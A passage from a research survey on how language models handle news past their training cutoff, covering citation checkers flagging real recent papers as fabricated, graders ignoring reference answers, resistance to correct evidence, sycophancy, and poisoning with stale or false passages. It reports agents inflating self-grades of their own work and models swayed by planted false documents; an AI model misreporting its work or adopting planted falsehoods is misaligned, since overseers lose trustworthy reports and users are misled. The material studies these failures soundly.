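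*Your agents are not time aware* had agents rebuild existing programs and then grade their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20% on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a mark in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10%. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

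Opus 5 may only look modest because it averaged 96.8% on these tasks, which left it almost no room to overestimate. When its work on one program, php-src, went badly, it guessed around 70%, as Sol did, while the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. A model that gives itself a fairly high mark for everything will look modest when it does well and overconfident when it does badly. One commenter also pointed out that asking a model how well it did after it has delivered the work may imply that something is wrong. Opus 4.8 received the question together with the task, so the two results are hard to compare.

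The same caution applies to the studies that find overconfidence. Researchers usually choose tasks that models often fail, because a test every model passes is of little use. On such tasks, a model with only a vague idea of its abilities will tend to guess too high. Other questions may reveal more about a model's self-knowledge than asking it for a probability. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in *Beyond Confidence* and found that a model's ratings of the effort a task needs and of its own ability predicted failure at least as well as its stated confidence in most settings. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *AwarenessBench* that most of the 18 models they tested were well below human participants in metacognition, which includes matching confidence to correctness.

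A model can therefore overrate its chance of completing a task, overestimate the time it will need, and believe that a newer model doesn't exist. Its training data is out of date on all three, but only the last two errors underestimate AI. Overconfidence might make some news easier to accept, because a model that thinks it could solve a hard problem has less reason to doubt that another AI system did. But a model may judge a task by how familiar it looks and a report about AI by the long record of exaggerated claims, so it could be confident about the task and still doubt the report. None of these studies measured both confidence in its own abilities and belief in AI news in the same model, so they don't show whether a low opinion of its own abilities contributes to a model's disbelief.

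## Citation checkers flag genuine recent papers as fabricated

When a chatbot wrongly denies a piece of news, the user can argue with it or look the matter up. A wrong denial is more serious when an organisation uses a language model to check other people's work, because it becomes an accusation. Academic conferences run this risk when they use software to find invented references, and researchers have measured how often language models used for this purpose reject genuine recent papers.

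### Why conferences screen references

A language model can produce a plausible title, author list and conference for a paper that nobody wrote. The AI-detection company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and found 53 with fabricated citations that peer reviewers had missed (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, *HALLMARK*, 2026). Some of these errors may be careless rather than dishonest. Fortune (2026) quotes a suggestion that authors may have given a model a partial description of a citation and asked it to format the reference.

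GPTZero had also found 50 fabricated citations in papers under review for ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Fortune that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. At the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, the organisers found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected those papers after human experts confirmed every case.

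ICLR treats invented references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them, so a false alarm could prevent an author from publishing. For its 2026 conference, which received 19,525 valid submissions, it used a system that extracted the references and looked for each one in several bibliographic databases and on the web. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reports that this system had a "significant false positive rate" but gives no figure. One cause, unrelated to training cutoffs, was that authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English, so the system could not find it.

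ICLR used software to flag references but left the decisions to people. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, reviewed the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. ICLR rejected 779 submissions for violations of all kinds but doesn't report how many had fabricated references.

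### How HALLMARK scores a checker

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger built HALLMARK to compare citation checkers. It contains 2,526 references in BibTeX, a standard format with separate fields for title, authors, venue and year. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, nearly all from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 each contain one of 14 kinds of fabrication. Some are easy to catch, such as an author called John Doe or a publication year of 2030. Others change one word of a real title, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need".

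In the basic test, a language model receives one reference and must label it valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The detection rate is the share of fabricated references that the model flags as hallucinated, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine ones that it flags. Both rates exclude references that the model labels uncertain. The prompt asks whether the title matches known work by the authors, and the model has no search tool, so it has to rely on stored knowledge.

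The benchmark counts a citation of a real paper as fabricated if it names the wrong conference or leaves out authors. Many people would call such a citation a mistake rather than a fabrication, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the conferences have not agreed on a definition. The definition affects which checker scores best, but it matters less for false positives, which are correct references flagged as fabricated.

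To test the effect of training cutoffs, Kim and colleagues assembled a separate set of 448 references. It has 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, taken from the computer science bibliography DBLP, and 148 fabrications.

### False alarms on papers from 2024 and 2025

GPT-5.1, whose training cutoff is September 2024, flagged 41.1% of the genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 as fabricated, and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models, including GPT-5.1, flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the recent papers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the largest increase, from 14.6% to 76.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose only to 75.9% because it was already 70.2% on the older papers.

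A rate of 41.1% on papers from well before the cutoff suggests that a model can be unfamiliar with a paper of any age. The large conferences publish thousands of papers a year, and few people write about most of them afterwards. GPT-5.1 apparently treats unfamiliar papers as suspicious, and every paper published after its cutoff is unfamiliar to it.

The overall figure of 75.9% probably understates the effect of the cutoff. Kim and colleagues class all the 2024 papers as later than GPT-5.1's cutoff, but several of that year's conferences took place before September. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate was 56.2% on the 2024 papers and 99.3% on the 2025 papers, where it accepted only one of the genuine papers it judged.

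Part of this could be because the model disbelieves the date. The prompt lists a year in the future as one of the 14 kinds of fabrication but doesn't give today's date, so a model that assumes it is 2024 would have reason to flag every paper from 2025. The model also has to name the kind of fabrication, so counting how often GPT-5.1 chose "future date" would help to test this. Adding the date to the prompt would be another easy test.

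The false-positive rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, going from 12.7% on the older papers to 12.0% on the recent ones for Sonnet, and from 7.2% to 7.3% for Opus. Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that these models handle unfamiliar papers better. Both have later training cutoffs than most of the others, estimated at no later than August 2025 for Sonnet and October 2025 for Opus. Their training data may have included the same DBLP records, so the models may have memorized the papers.

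Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 genuine recent papers and asked who wrote them. A paper counted as recalled if at least half of the surnames in the model's list and the true list combined appeared in both. Opus recalled 29% of the papers. When checking references, it accepted as valid 91% of the papers it recalled and 84% of those it did not. Sonnet accepted 87% and 50%, respectively. The researchers conclude that memory explains little of Opus's result and more of Sonnet's.

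This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. Recognising a title is easier than listing its authors, so Opus may have had some memory of papers counted as unknown in this test. But it did not accept everything, since it flagged 71.6% of the fabrications in the recent set.

GPT-5.1 recalled none of the 150 papers and flagged 92% of them. Its failure to recall a paper was therefore no evidence of fabrication, so it should have relied on how common fabrications are. Fabrications made up a third of the recent set and are far rarer in real submissions, so "hallucinated" was the wrong default for both. The prompt may have encouraged that default by describing 14 kinds of fabrication and no reasons why a genuine paper might look unfamiliar.

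A later cutoff reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. GPT-5.4, with a cutoff of August 2025, wrongly flagged 28.0% of the 2024 papers and 56.8% of the 2025 ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has a cutoff of June 2025 and still flagged 80.9% of the recent papers overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash share a cutoff of January 2025, but their rates were 25.0% and 59.5%. Differences in later training probably account for much of this variation.

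The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparisons between models. Rewording the prompt moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of models stayed much the same. When Kim and colleagues repeated the main test in September 2026 with the same model name and prompt, Opus 4.7 flagged 15.4% of the older genuine papers, up from 7.2% in May. They therefore compare old and recent papers only within the May results.

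### True and false flags in 1,000 references

Fabricated references are rare, so even a modest false-positive rate produces mostly false flags. Suppose a conference checks 1,000 references, of which 2% are fabricated. That gives 20 fabricated references and 980 genuine ones. The share of flags that are correct is

correct share = (D × p) ÷ (D × p + F × (1 − p))

where D is the detection rate, F is the false-positive rate and p is the share of references that are fabricated. For GPT-5.1 on older papers, D is 83.7% and F is 41.1%, so it flags about 17 of the 20 fabrications and 403 of the 980 genuine references. On recent papers, D rises to 95.8% and F to 75.9%. The table applies the same calculation to the two Claude models, using the May results.

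| Model | Papers | Fabrications flagged (of 20) | Genuine references flagged (of 980) | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2021–2023 | 17 | 403 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2024–2025 | 19 | 744 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2021–2023 | 16 | 124 | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2024–2025 | 16 | 118 | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2021–2023 | 15 | 71 | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2024–2025 | 14 | 72 | 16.7% |

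GPT-5.1's higher detection rate on recent papers is not an improvement. Only 2.5% of the references it flags are fabricated, so someone would have to check 763 references by hand to find 19 fabrications. A checker that flagged all 1,000 references would catch every fabrication and be right 2% of the time, which is barely worse.

Even Opus's results would be hard to use without human review. If a paper has 40 genuine references and Opus has an independent 7.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.927⁴⁰, or about 95%. A conference that rejected every paper with a flagged reference would reject nearly all such papers.

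The assumed 2% fabrication rate is probably too high for accepted papers. GPTZero found about 100 fabricated citations in the NeurIPS papers, or roughly one in 2,400 references if those papers had 50 references each. At that rate, Opus would produce more than 200 false flags for every correct one, though the audit may have missed many fabrications.

### Reminding the model of its cutoff

The simplest fix Kim and colleagues tried was to add a few sentences to the prompt. They reminded the model that its training data has a cutoff and told it to answer "uncertain" if the paper could be from after the cutoff or if it could not recall the paper with confidence.

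With this reminder, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate on the recent papers fell from 75.9% to zero. But that rate excludes the references GPT-5.1 marked "uncertain", which made up 94.4% of the recent set and left only about 25 of 448. Many of those 25 may have been obvious fakes, because the set includes 21 fabrications with a year in the future. GPT-5.1 also marked 52.7% of a sample of older references "uncertain", and Qwen3-235B did so for 99.8% of the recent references and 95.3% of the older ones.

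Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective. It abstained on 48.9% of the recent references and 8.7% of the older ones, and its false-positive rate fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. (The starting rate differs from the earlier 12.0% because the researchers ran this experiment in July.) Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little. It abstained on 19.2% of the recent references and still wrongly flagged 47.0% of the genuine papers it judged. Yet in the Lodz tests it had declined to answer 99% of questions from after its cutoff, so a model that usually declines such questions may still call an unfamiliar paper fake.

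Kim and colleagues describe the response of GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B as mostly blanket abstention, but the reminder's wording partly explains this. The model is told to answer "uncertain" whenever it cannot recall a paper, however old the paper is, and GPT-5.1 recalls very few. The reminder also omits the cutoff and today's date, so the model has to rely on its own estimate of the cutoff, which is often wrong. A fairer test would include both dates and instruct the model to abstain only on papers from the last months before the cutoff or later.

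Abstaining is still much better than a false accusation, because the conference then knows that the model cannot help with the reference, and someone can look it up instead. But abstaining saves little work when the model does it for nearly every reference.

### Treating one missing record as proof

Giving two models tools to look papers up made them flag more genuine papers as fabricated. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five queries per reference to CrossRef and OpenAlex, two large databases of publications, and to the preprint server arXiv. Its detection rate on the 2021–2023 set rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose more, from 12.7% to 43.1%, when the researchers gave it their own checking program, bibtex-updater, as a tool.

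The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, but each of these databases lacks many genuine papers. Suppose each of three databases lacks a third of genuine papers, independently of the others. Flagging every paper missing from at least one database would wrongly flag 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of genuine papers, while flagging only those missing from all three would wrongly flag (1/3)³, or about 4%.

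Kim and colleagues searched three databases for every title in a set of references and applied fixed rules to the results, with no language model involved. A rule that flagged a reference if any database lacked it had a false-positive rate of 72.9%, compared with 4.9% for a rule that flagged it only if all three lacked it. Both rules used the same search results, so the difference comes entirely from how they treat a missing record.

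The stricter rule caught only 25.1% of the fabrications, while the looser one caught 83.5%. Many fabricated references combine a real title with the wrong authors or conference, so a search for the title finds the real paper. A good checker therefore also has to compare the other fields. A record with different authors is direct evidence of an error, whereas a missing record may only show that the database is incomplete.

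The researchers' instructions may have contributed to Sonnet's false flags. They told the model that a result such as "not found" suggests a fabricated reference. They also warned it that the tool "is evidence, not an oracle", but did not explain that the tool might not find a genuine paper.

Kim and colleagues report that CrossRef, OpenAlex and the search engine Semantic Scholar take weeks to months to add new preprints. A paper from last month may therefore be absent from both the databases and the model's training data simply because it is new. Database queries can also fail for technical reasons. Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key during the evaluation, and OpenAlex began to require a key in early 2026. If a checker treats a failed query as an empty result, it can flag a real paper as possibly fabricated.

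### A two-stage check

Kim and colleagues got their best results by using a language model only for references that fixed rules couldn't classify. Their program, bibtex-updater, first applies these rules to compare each reference with database records and labels it verified, fabricated or uncertain. The uncertain references then go to the language model, which can make further lookups.

In the main set of 1,119 references, the program classified 882 and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 151, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided. If the undecided references count as flags, the combined system caught 99.0% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine references. In the example of 1,000 references, it would flag all 20 fabrications and 36 genuine papers, so about 35% of its flags would be correct.

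The researchers have a stake in this result because Reizinger wrote bibtex-updater. The team developed the tool alongside the benchmark's categories of fabrication, so it may do better on HALLMARK than on errors its developers had not considered. The team discloses this, excludes the tool from its ranking and describes the tool's scores as an upper limit.

It is also unclear how well the system would handle new papers, because its published scores are based almost entirely on papers from 2021 to 2023. The program recognised nearly all the genuine papers from their database records, so Sonnet had to judge very few of them. A paper too new for the databases would be more likely to reach Sonnet, which might flag it for being unfamiliar. Sending such papers to a person would be safer.

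### Reviewers and graders with outdated knowledge

HALLMARK contains mostly machine learning papers, but it doesn't test whether a checker is more suspicious of a paper about a new AI system than of other recent work. The evidence on that comes from individual cases, such as BugBot, the code reviewer that denied that Claude 4 existed. The programmer who reported it in *FALSE BUG* guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and that its prompt didn't include the date. If so, BugBot lacked the date, which would have given it a reason to expect new models.

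Automated graders can make a similar mistake. Developers often use a language model to mark another model's answers against a reference answer. The grader only has to compare the two, so its stored knowledge should not affect the mark. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen graders by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. The graders then received some answers that matched the false reference, which they should have marked as correct, and some that matched the original.

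Many graders relied on their stored knowledge instead of the reference answer. In one case, the reference answer was "Lando Norris" and the grader still rejected an answer that named Norris. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when researchers replaced each reference answer with a random one of the same type. A grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement matched the grader's stored knowledge, so the graders were evidently able to do the task.

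The researchers invented the false references, so the graders' stored knowledge was correct in this experiment. For an event after the training cutoff, the reference would be correct, but a grader with no record of the event would face the same conflict between the reference and its stored knowledge.

Surprising references lowered scores more than plausible ones. On FreshQA, a question set that includes changing facts, GPT-4o lost 32.8 percentage points with random replacements and 8.4 with plausible ones. This suggests an outdated grader would accept a new office-holder more readily than an AI result it judges impossible.

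Newer models and explicit reasoning seem to reduce the problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On one set of general-knowledge questions with random replacements, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 28.9 points, while the version trained to reason before answering lost 7.2. Lee and colleagues found that telling graders to reason step by step, or giving them more detailed instructions, did not solve the problem.

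## What models do when shown correct evidence

A search tool helps only if the model believes the results. Lee and colleagues tested graders that had the reference answer in their context and often ignored it, and a chatbot could treat a news article the same way. In 2026, several teams measured how often models keep a wrong belief after receiving a document that corrects it.

### Verdicts before and after the evidence

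*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), a test that records a model's opinion of a claim before the model reads any evidence. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) The model sees the claim alone and must choose "support" or "refute". It answers repeatedly, with some randomness, and the main results use ten runs. PAVE classes the model's opinion as "known" if every run gives the same verdict and as "unknown" otherwise. The verdict is also right or wrong, so there are four possible starting states.

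The model then judges the claim again with a passage that settles it. The correction rate is

CR = wrong first verdicts that become right after correct evidence ÷ all wrong first verdicts

A second measure, the persistence rate, is the share of initially correct verdicts that a model keeps when shown a passage the researchers have altered to make it false.

For recent events, Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's "Current events" pages for 2024 and 2025, and used the sources Wikipedia cites as evidence. All the events came after the seven models' training cutoffs. Because the researchers kept only claims that the models first got wrong, the results don't show how often models initially deny recent news. Every claim was true, so each wrong verdict was a denial, though PAVE gave the models no option to say "I can't tell".

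The table shows how many of these denials survived correct evidence. The other two columns concern older claims from fact-checking sites.

| Model | Recent claims: denials left after correct evidence | Older claims: wrong verdicts left after correct evidence | Older claims: right verdicts lost to false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75.45% | 47% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.57% | 48% | 45% |
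| Mistral 7B | 63.68% | 73% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.04% | 73% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.78% | 57% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.47% | 68% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.67% | 66% | 69% |

Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, seems to have almost no trouble with recent events. On older claims, false evidence made it give up 69% of its right verdicts, more than any other model. Correct evidence fixed only a third of its wrong ones, so it doesn't simply follow whatever it reads. A habit of answering "support" whenever a passage comes with the claim would fit all three results. Every recent claim in PAVE is true, so a model with that habit would get them all right without understanding the evidence.

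Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern. They corrected just over half of their wrong verdicts on older claims but only about a quarter on recent ones. They may disbelieve the dates, since the claims can include ones such as "On May 18 2025". Or they may tend to answer "refute" in general, which would cause the most errors on a set of true claims. Adding false claims about recent events or stating today's date would help distinguish these explanations.

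The stability of a model's first verdict across runs predicts correction less well for recent claims than for older ones. On older claims, all seven models corrected unstable wrong verdicts more often than stable ones. GPT-4o mini, for example, corrected 58% of the unstable ones and 25% of the stable ones. On recent claims, Gemini and Qwen3-32B corrected the stable ones more often, one slightly and the other clearly. Phi-4 gave the same wrong verdict in every run for 95% of the recent claims. These events postdate its training, so its consistency more likely reflects a tendency to refute unfamiliar claims than confidence based on knowledge.

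Sun and colleagues left out recent claims that a model judged correctly without evidence, because they couldn't tell reasoning from luck. In one case, GPT-4o mini gave its cutoff as October 2023 but supported a claim that the football club Everton would play their last match at Goodison Park in May 2025. The model had information about the club's planned move and roughly when the season ends. The researchers call its answer a hallucination because the exact date couldn't have been available to it. But when the only alternative is to refute the claim, supporting it seems better.

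### Newer models and the page they didn't open

None of the models in PAVE is newer than 2025, and several are small. Size seems to help, since Llama 3 70B was much better than smaller models in its family at accepting correct evidence while resisting false evidence. Tests of more recent models also give better results, although they use different tasks.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including athletes' clubs, company results and drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and six configurations of open models. Without search, the models judged claims about these facts with 46% to 58% accuracy, which is close to chance. With OpenAI's search tool, Luna reached 97.5%.

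One of Luna's failures shows how a search can go wrong without any disbelief. Asked on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Across the models in the controlled part of the study, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened.

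Walters and colleagues then tested separately whether models could find the right page and whether they believed it. They gave three open models 50 outdated claims, each naming an athlete's former club as the current one. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 25 of them with no evidence, 14 when it had to find the right Wikipedia page among ten search results, and none when the page was already in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 of 47 with the search results and 1 of 50 with the page. The smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49 with the correct page in the prompt.

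The researchers also checked which club ranked highest inside the models at each layer, one of the successive stages of the computation. In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club ranked higher for some layers, but the old one overtook it near the end. The page evidently influenced the computation but did not determine the answer. However, the prompt for this experiment also contained a list of facts that placed the player at the old club, so both the context and the model's stored knowledge supported the old answer.

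These results make it likely that many current failures happen before the model reads the correct document. Suzgun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from same-day BBC stories, where chatbots nearly always extracted the right answer once they found the right source. But a transfer or a new chief executive is an ordinary event, and neither study tested whether a model also believes a correct page about something it considers impossible.

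Accepting a correct page also shows little about a model's judgement if it would have accepted a false one. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 1,802 questions based on events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' cutoffs, and paired each question with a true and a false passage. When the prompt allowed them to use both the passage and stored knowledge, the models answered 72% to 87% of the questions correctly with the true passages and gave the planted answer to 72% to 94% with the false ones. GPT-5.1 scored 86.9% on true passages and adopted 92.0% of the false answers. The passages named no sources, so the models had little except plausibility to judge them by.

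Asking the models to check the passage first did not solve this. In their "Verify" prompt, Lai and Huang told the model to decide whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, answer mainly from it if so, and otherwise abstain. With this prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted false answers 60.9% of the time instead of 71.6%, but its accuracy on true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%. In 290 cases it replaced a correct answer with an abstention.

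The wording of the task may explain part of the difference between these results and PAVE's. The questions in FutureBench, like those of Suzgun and colleagues, mostly presuppose that the event happened, while PAVE has the model judge whether it did. Someone who doubts the news usually wants that kind of judgment, and PAVE's results suggest that models are more likely to keep denying an event when asked to make one.

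### A user's statement and a document's

Research on conflicts between stored knowledge and context goes back to at least 2021. Lai and Huang trace it to Longpre and colleagues, who swapped names in passages to see whether models would answer from the altered text. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models readily abandon a stored answer when the evidence against it is coherent. *ClashEval*, by Wu, Wu and Zou, also from 2024, found that models are less likely to follow a passage when they are confident in their own answer or when the passage departs far from it, as an article about a surprising AI result does.

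These studies compare a model's stored knowledge with a text, but a chat also includes a user, who may disagree with both. To include the user, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic, together with a right or wrong statement from a user, a document or both. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, they estimated that a correct statement from a user multiplied the odds of a right answer by 7.9, and one from a document by 10.5.

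Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Training for conversation increased the relative influence of documents, lowering the Llama models' average ratio of user influence to document influence from 1.19 to 0.85. Most models were also easily swayed by either source. They adopted a correct statement in 78% to 90% of cases where they had been wrong, but kept a correct answer in only 31% to 41% of cases where the source contradicted it.

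When two sources contradicted each other, the models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This ranking is a reasonable default for news, but AI results often first appear in a post by one researcher, as the Jacobian counterexample did.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar comparison on the newer models GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions a model had answered correctly and added a statement supporting a wrong option. The models changed their answers far more often when the statement came from an apparently credible outside source than when it expressed the user's belief, and the effect grew with the source's stated record of accuracy. When a user and such a source backed different wrong answers,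 models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

How the information reached the model made less difference. A wrong answer returned by a lookup tool was especially persuasive, but most models responded nearly as strongly when the user reported what the tool had returned. ChatGPT, however, rejected both Brian Earp's quotation from The New York Times and his account of the search results. Exam questions may be a poor guide to cases like his, because on an exam question a model can attribute the conflict to a mistake in its own reasoning, whereas ChatGPT could readily explain why people might confuse Machado's prizes.

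Developers try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, but Shapira and colleagues found that models which resist users more also resist good sources more. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from a user and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct and addressed a question the model had got wrong, so a model that could always tell good suggestions from bad would have adopted about 50%. Opus 5 therefore adopted too few suggestions and Sonnet 5 too many.

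System prompts that warned models against agreeing with users had the same side effect. Models adopted the user's suggestions less often, but also the source's, with a correlation of 0.87 across the four newer models. A developer who tells a model to stand up to users may therefore also make it less likely to believe a genuine article.

### When the retrieved document is out of date

Believing retrieved text is a mistake when the text is obsolete. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had reversed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. An older explanation of the doctrine is genuine and was once correct, but it now gives the wrong answer.

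The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then supplied the outdated document and counted how many answers became wrong. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's answers became wrong. Instructing the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. Newer models were also affected, with GPT-5.5 changing 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading a single outdated document.

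Models dismiss correct news in PAVE but give up correct answers when shown outdated documents. The tests use different models and tasks, but the training data may also help explain the difference. After a recent reversal, most of the text a model has learned from still supports the old answer. Ahmed and colleagues found that, without any document, models answered questions about long-settled medical reversals almost perfectly, while on recent ones GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. An outdated document therefore supports an answer the model has seen many times in training, while a news report contradicts one.

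To test whether dates help models recognize outdated guidance, the researchers took 50 of the reversals and showed models the same old document with two different dates for the question, one before the guidance expired and one after. The models changed their answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the expiry date was in a sentence or a table.

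Large models can evidently use an expiry date when they have one, but web pages rarely include one. A page from June 2026 that calls the Jacobian conjecture open has no note that this stopped being true on 19 July, and a search for the conjecture will find many such pages. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking search results partly by recency and by signs that a newer document had replaced an older one. This reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

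### Warnings about misinformation

A model that believes whatever it retrieves is easy to deceive, so developers have reason to warn it, but a warning could also make it doubt true news. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested this on GPT-4o mini with claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff. Forty were true, and 240 were false claims that GPT-4o had written about the same events. The model played an American survey respondent and rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, without seeing any evidence.

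With no warning, the true claims averaged 4.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and the false ones 3.25. Guo and colleagues then warned the model about 13 groups of persuasion tactics, such as appeals to authority and to fear, which they had identified in more than 200,000 fact-checked claims. They also reminded it that using such a tactic doesn't make a claim false. The average for true claims rose to 4.69 and the average for false ones fell to 2.63, so the warning made the model more accurate on both kinds of claim.

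Without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, its belief in true claims rose. The model had learned to spot persuasive language and apparently treated it as a sign of falsehood in true claims. This matters for AI news because company announcements of real advances usually quote experts and use dramatic language.

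Both models were playing a character, so their ratings may differ from the opinions they would give as assistants. The same briefings had no such effect on people. In a separate experiment with 749 American adults, average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 with each briefing and without one.

Lai and Huang tested a blunter warning, telling models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that their own knowledge took precedence. On events from before the cutoff, all five models adopted fewer false answers, and their accuracy on true passages changed by less than one percentage point. On recent events, Lai and Huang tested the warning only with OpenAI's o4-mini. Its adoption of false answers fell from 82.3% to 75.2%, and its accuracy on true passages fell by 2.5 points.

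That small loss probably understates the danger when a model's beliefs are outdated. The models could answer at most 10% of the recent questions without a passage, and many of the others are about details on which a model has no firm belief. But a model with an old cutoff has a confident answer about who governs Venezuela. The prompt describes a passage that contradicts that answer as "likely wrong", and ChatGPT used the same reasoning against Earp's newspaper. A safer prompt would make an exception for anything that could have changed since the cutoff.

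### Repairs beyond retrieval

Sun and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the model unchanged. It samples the model's verdict several times with the evidence and several times without, and measures how much each set of answers varies:

variation = H(average p) − average H(p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to "true" in one run, and H is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half. If the evidence increases the variation in the answers by more than a set threshold, the method discards the evidence and keeps the stored answer. This gave the best accuracy for four of six models, but that accuracy was only 57% to 63% when averaged over correct and false evidence.

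For news from after the cutoff, the rule could keep a model from correcting a false denial. Suppose that, without evidence, a model denies an event in all five runs, giving it p = 0.01 each time. After reading a correct article, it gives p = 0.9 in three runs and 0.1 in two. The variation rises from zero to about 0.51, well above the threshold of 0.06 to 0.08. The method therefore discards the article as faulty evidence, even though the variation rose because the article corrected the model in three runs.

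Training can change how a model weighs its sources. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that mix correct and incorrect statements from users and documents, and report that this made the models significantly better at telling correct statements from incorrect ones. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini also suggest that a developer can remove a model's doubt about the date by changing the example answers used in training.

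Editing a model's parameters directly to remove an unwanted habit is riskier. Shapira and colleagues found a very small set of parameters in open models that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models became much less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The two behaviours share some parameters, so it is hard to remove one without weakening the other.

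A developer could instead teach the model the news itself, most directly by continuing to train it on recent text. But this risks catastrophic forgetting, and the model may not be able to use a new fact flexibly. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models often couldn't then say who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They didn't have this problem when the statement was in the context.

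Knowledge editing aims to change one fact without retraining the whole model. A well-known method, ROME, treats part of a middle layer as a lookup table and adjusts it so that a given subject returns a new answer. Such edits work well on the fact itself but often fail to update other facts that depend on it. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong and colleagues changed facts such as who the British prime minister is, then asked questions that depend on them, such as whom the prime minister is married to. Edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but did badly on the dependent questions. Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They also found that stating the new fact in the context worked better than the editing methods they tested.

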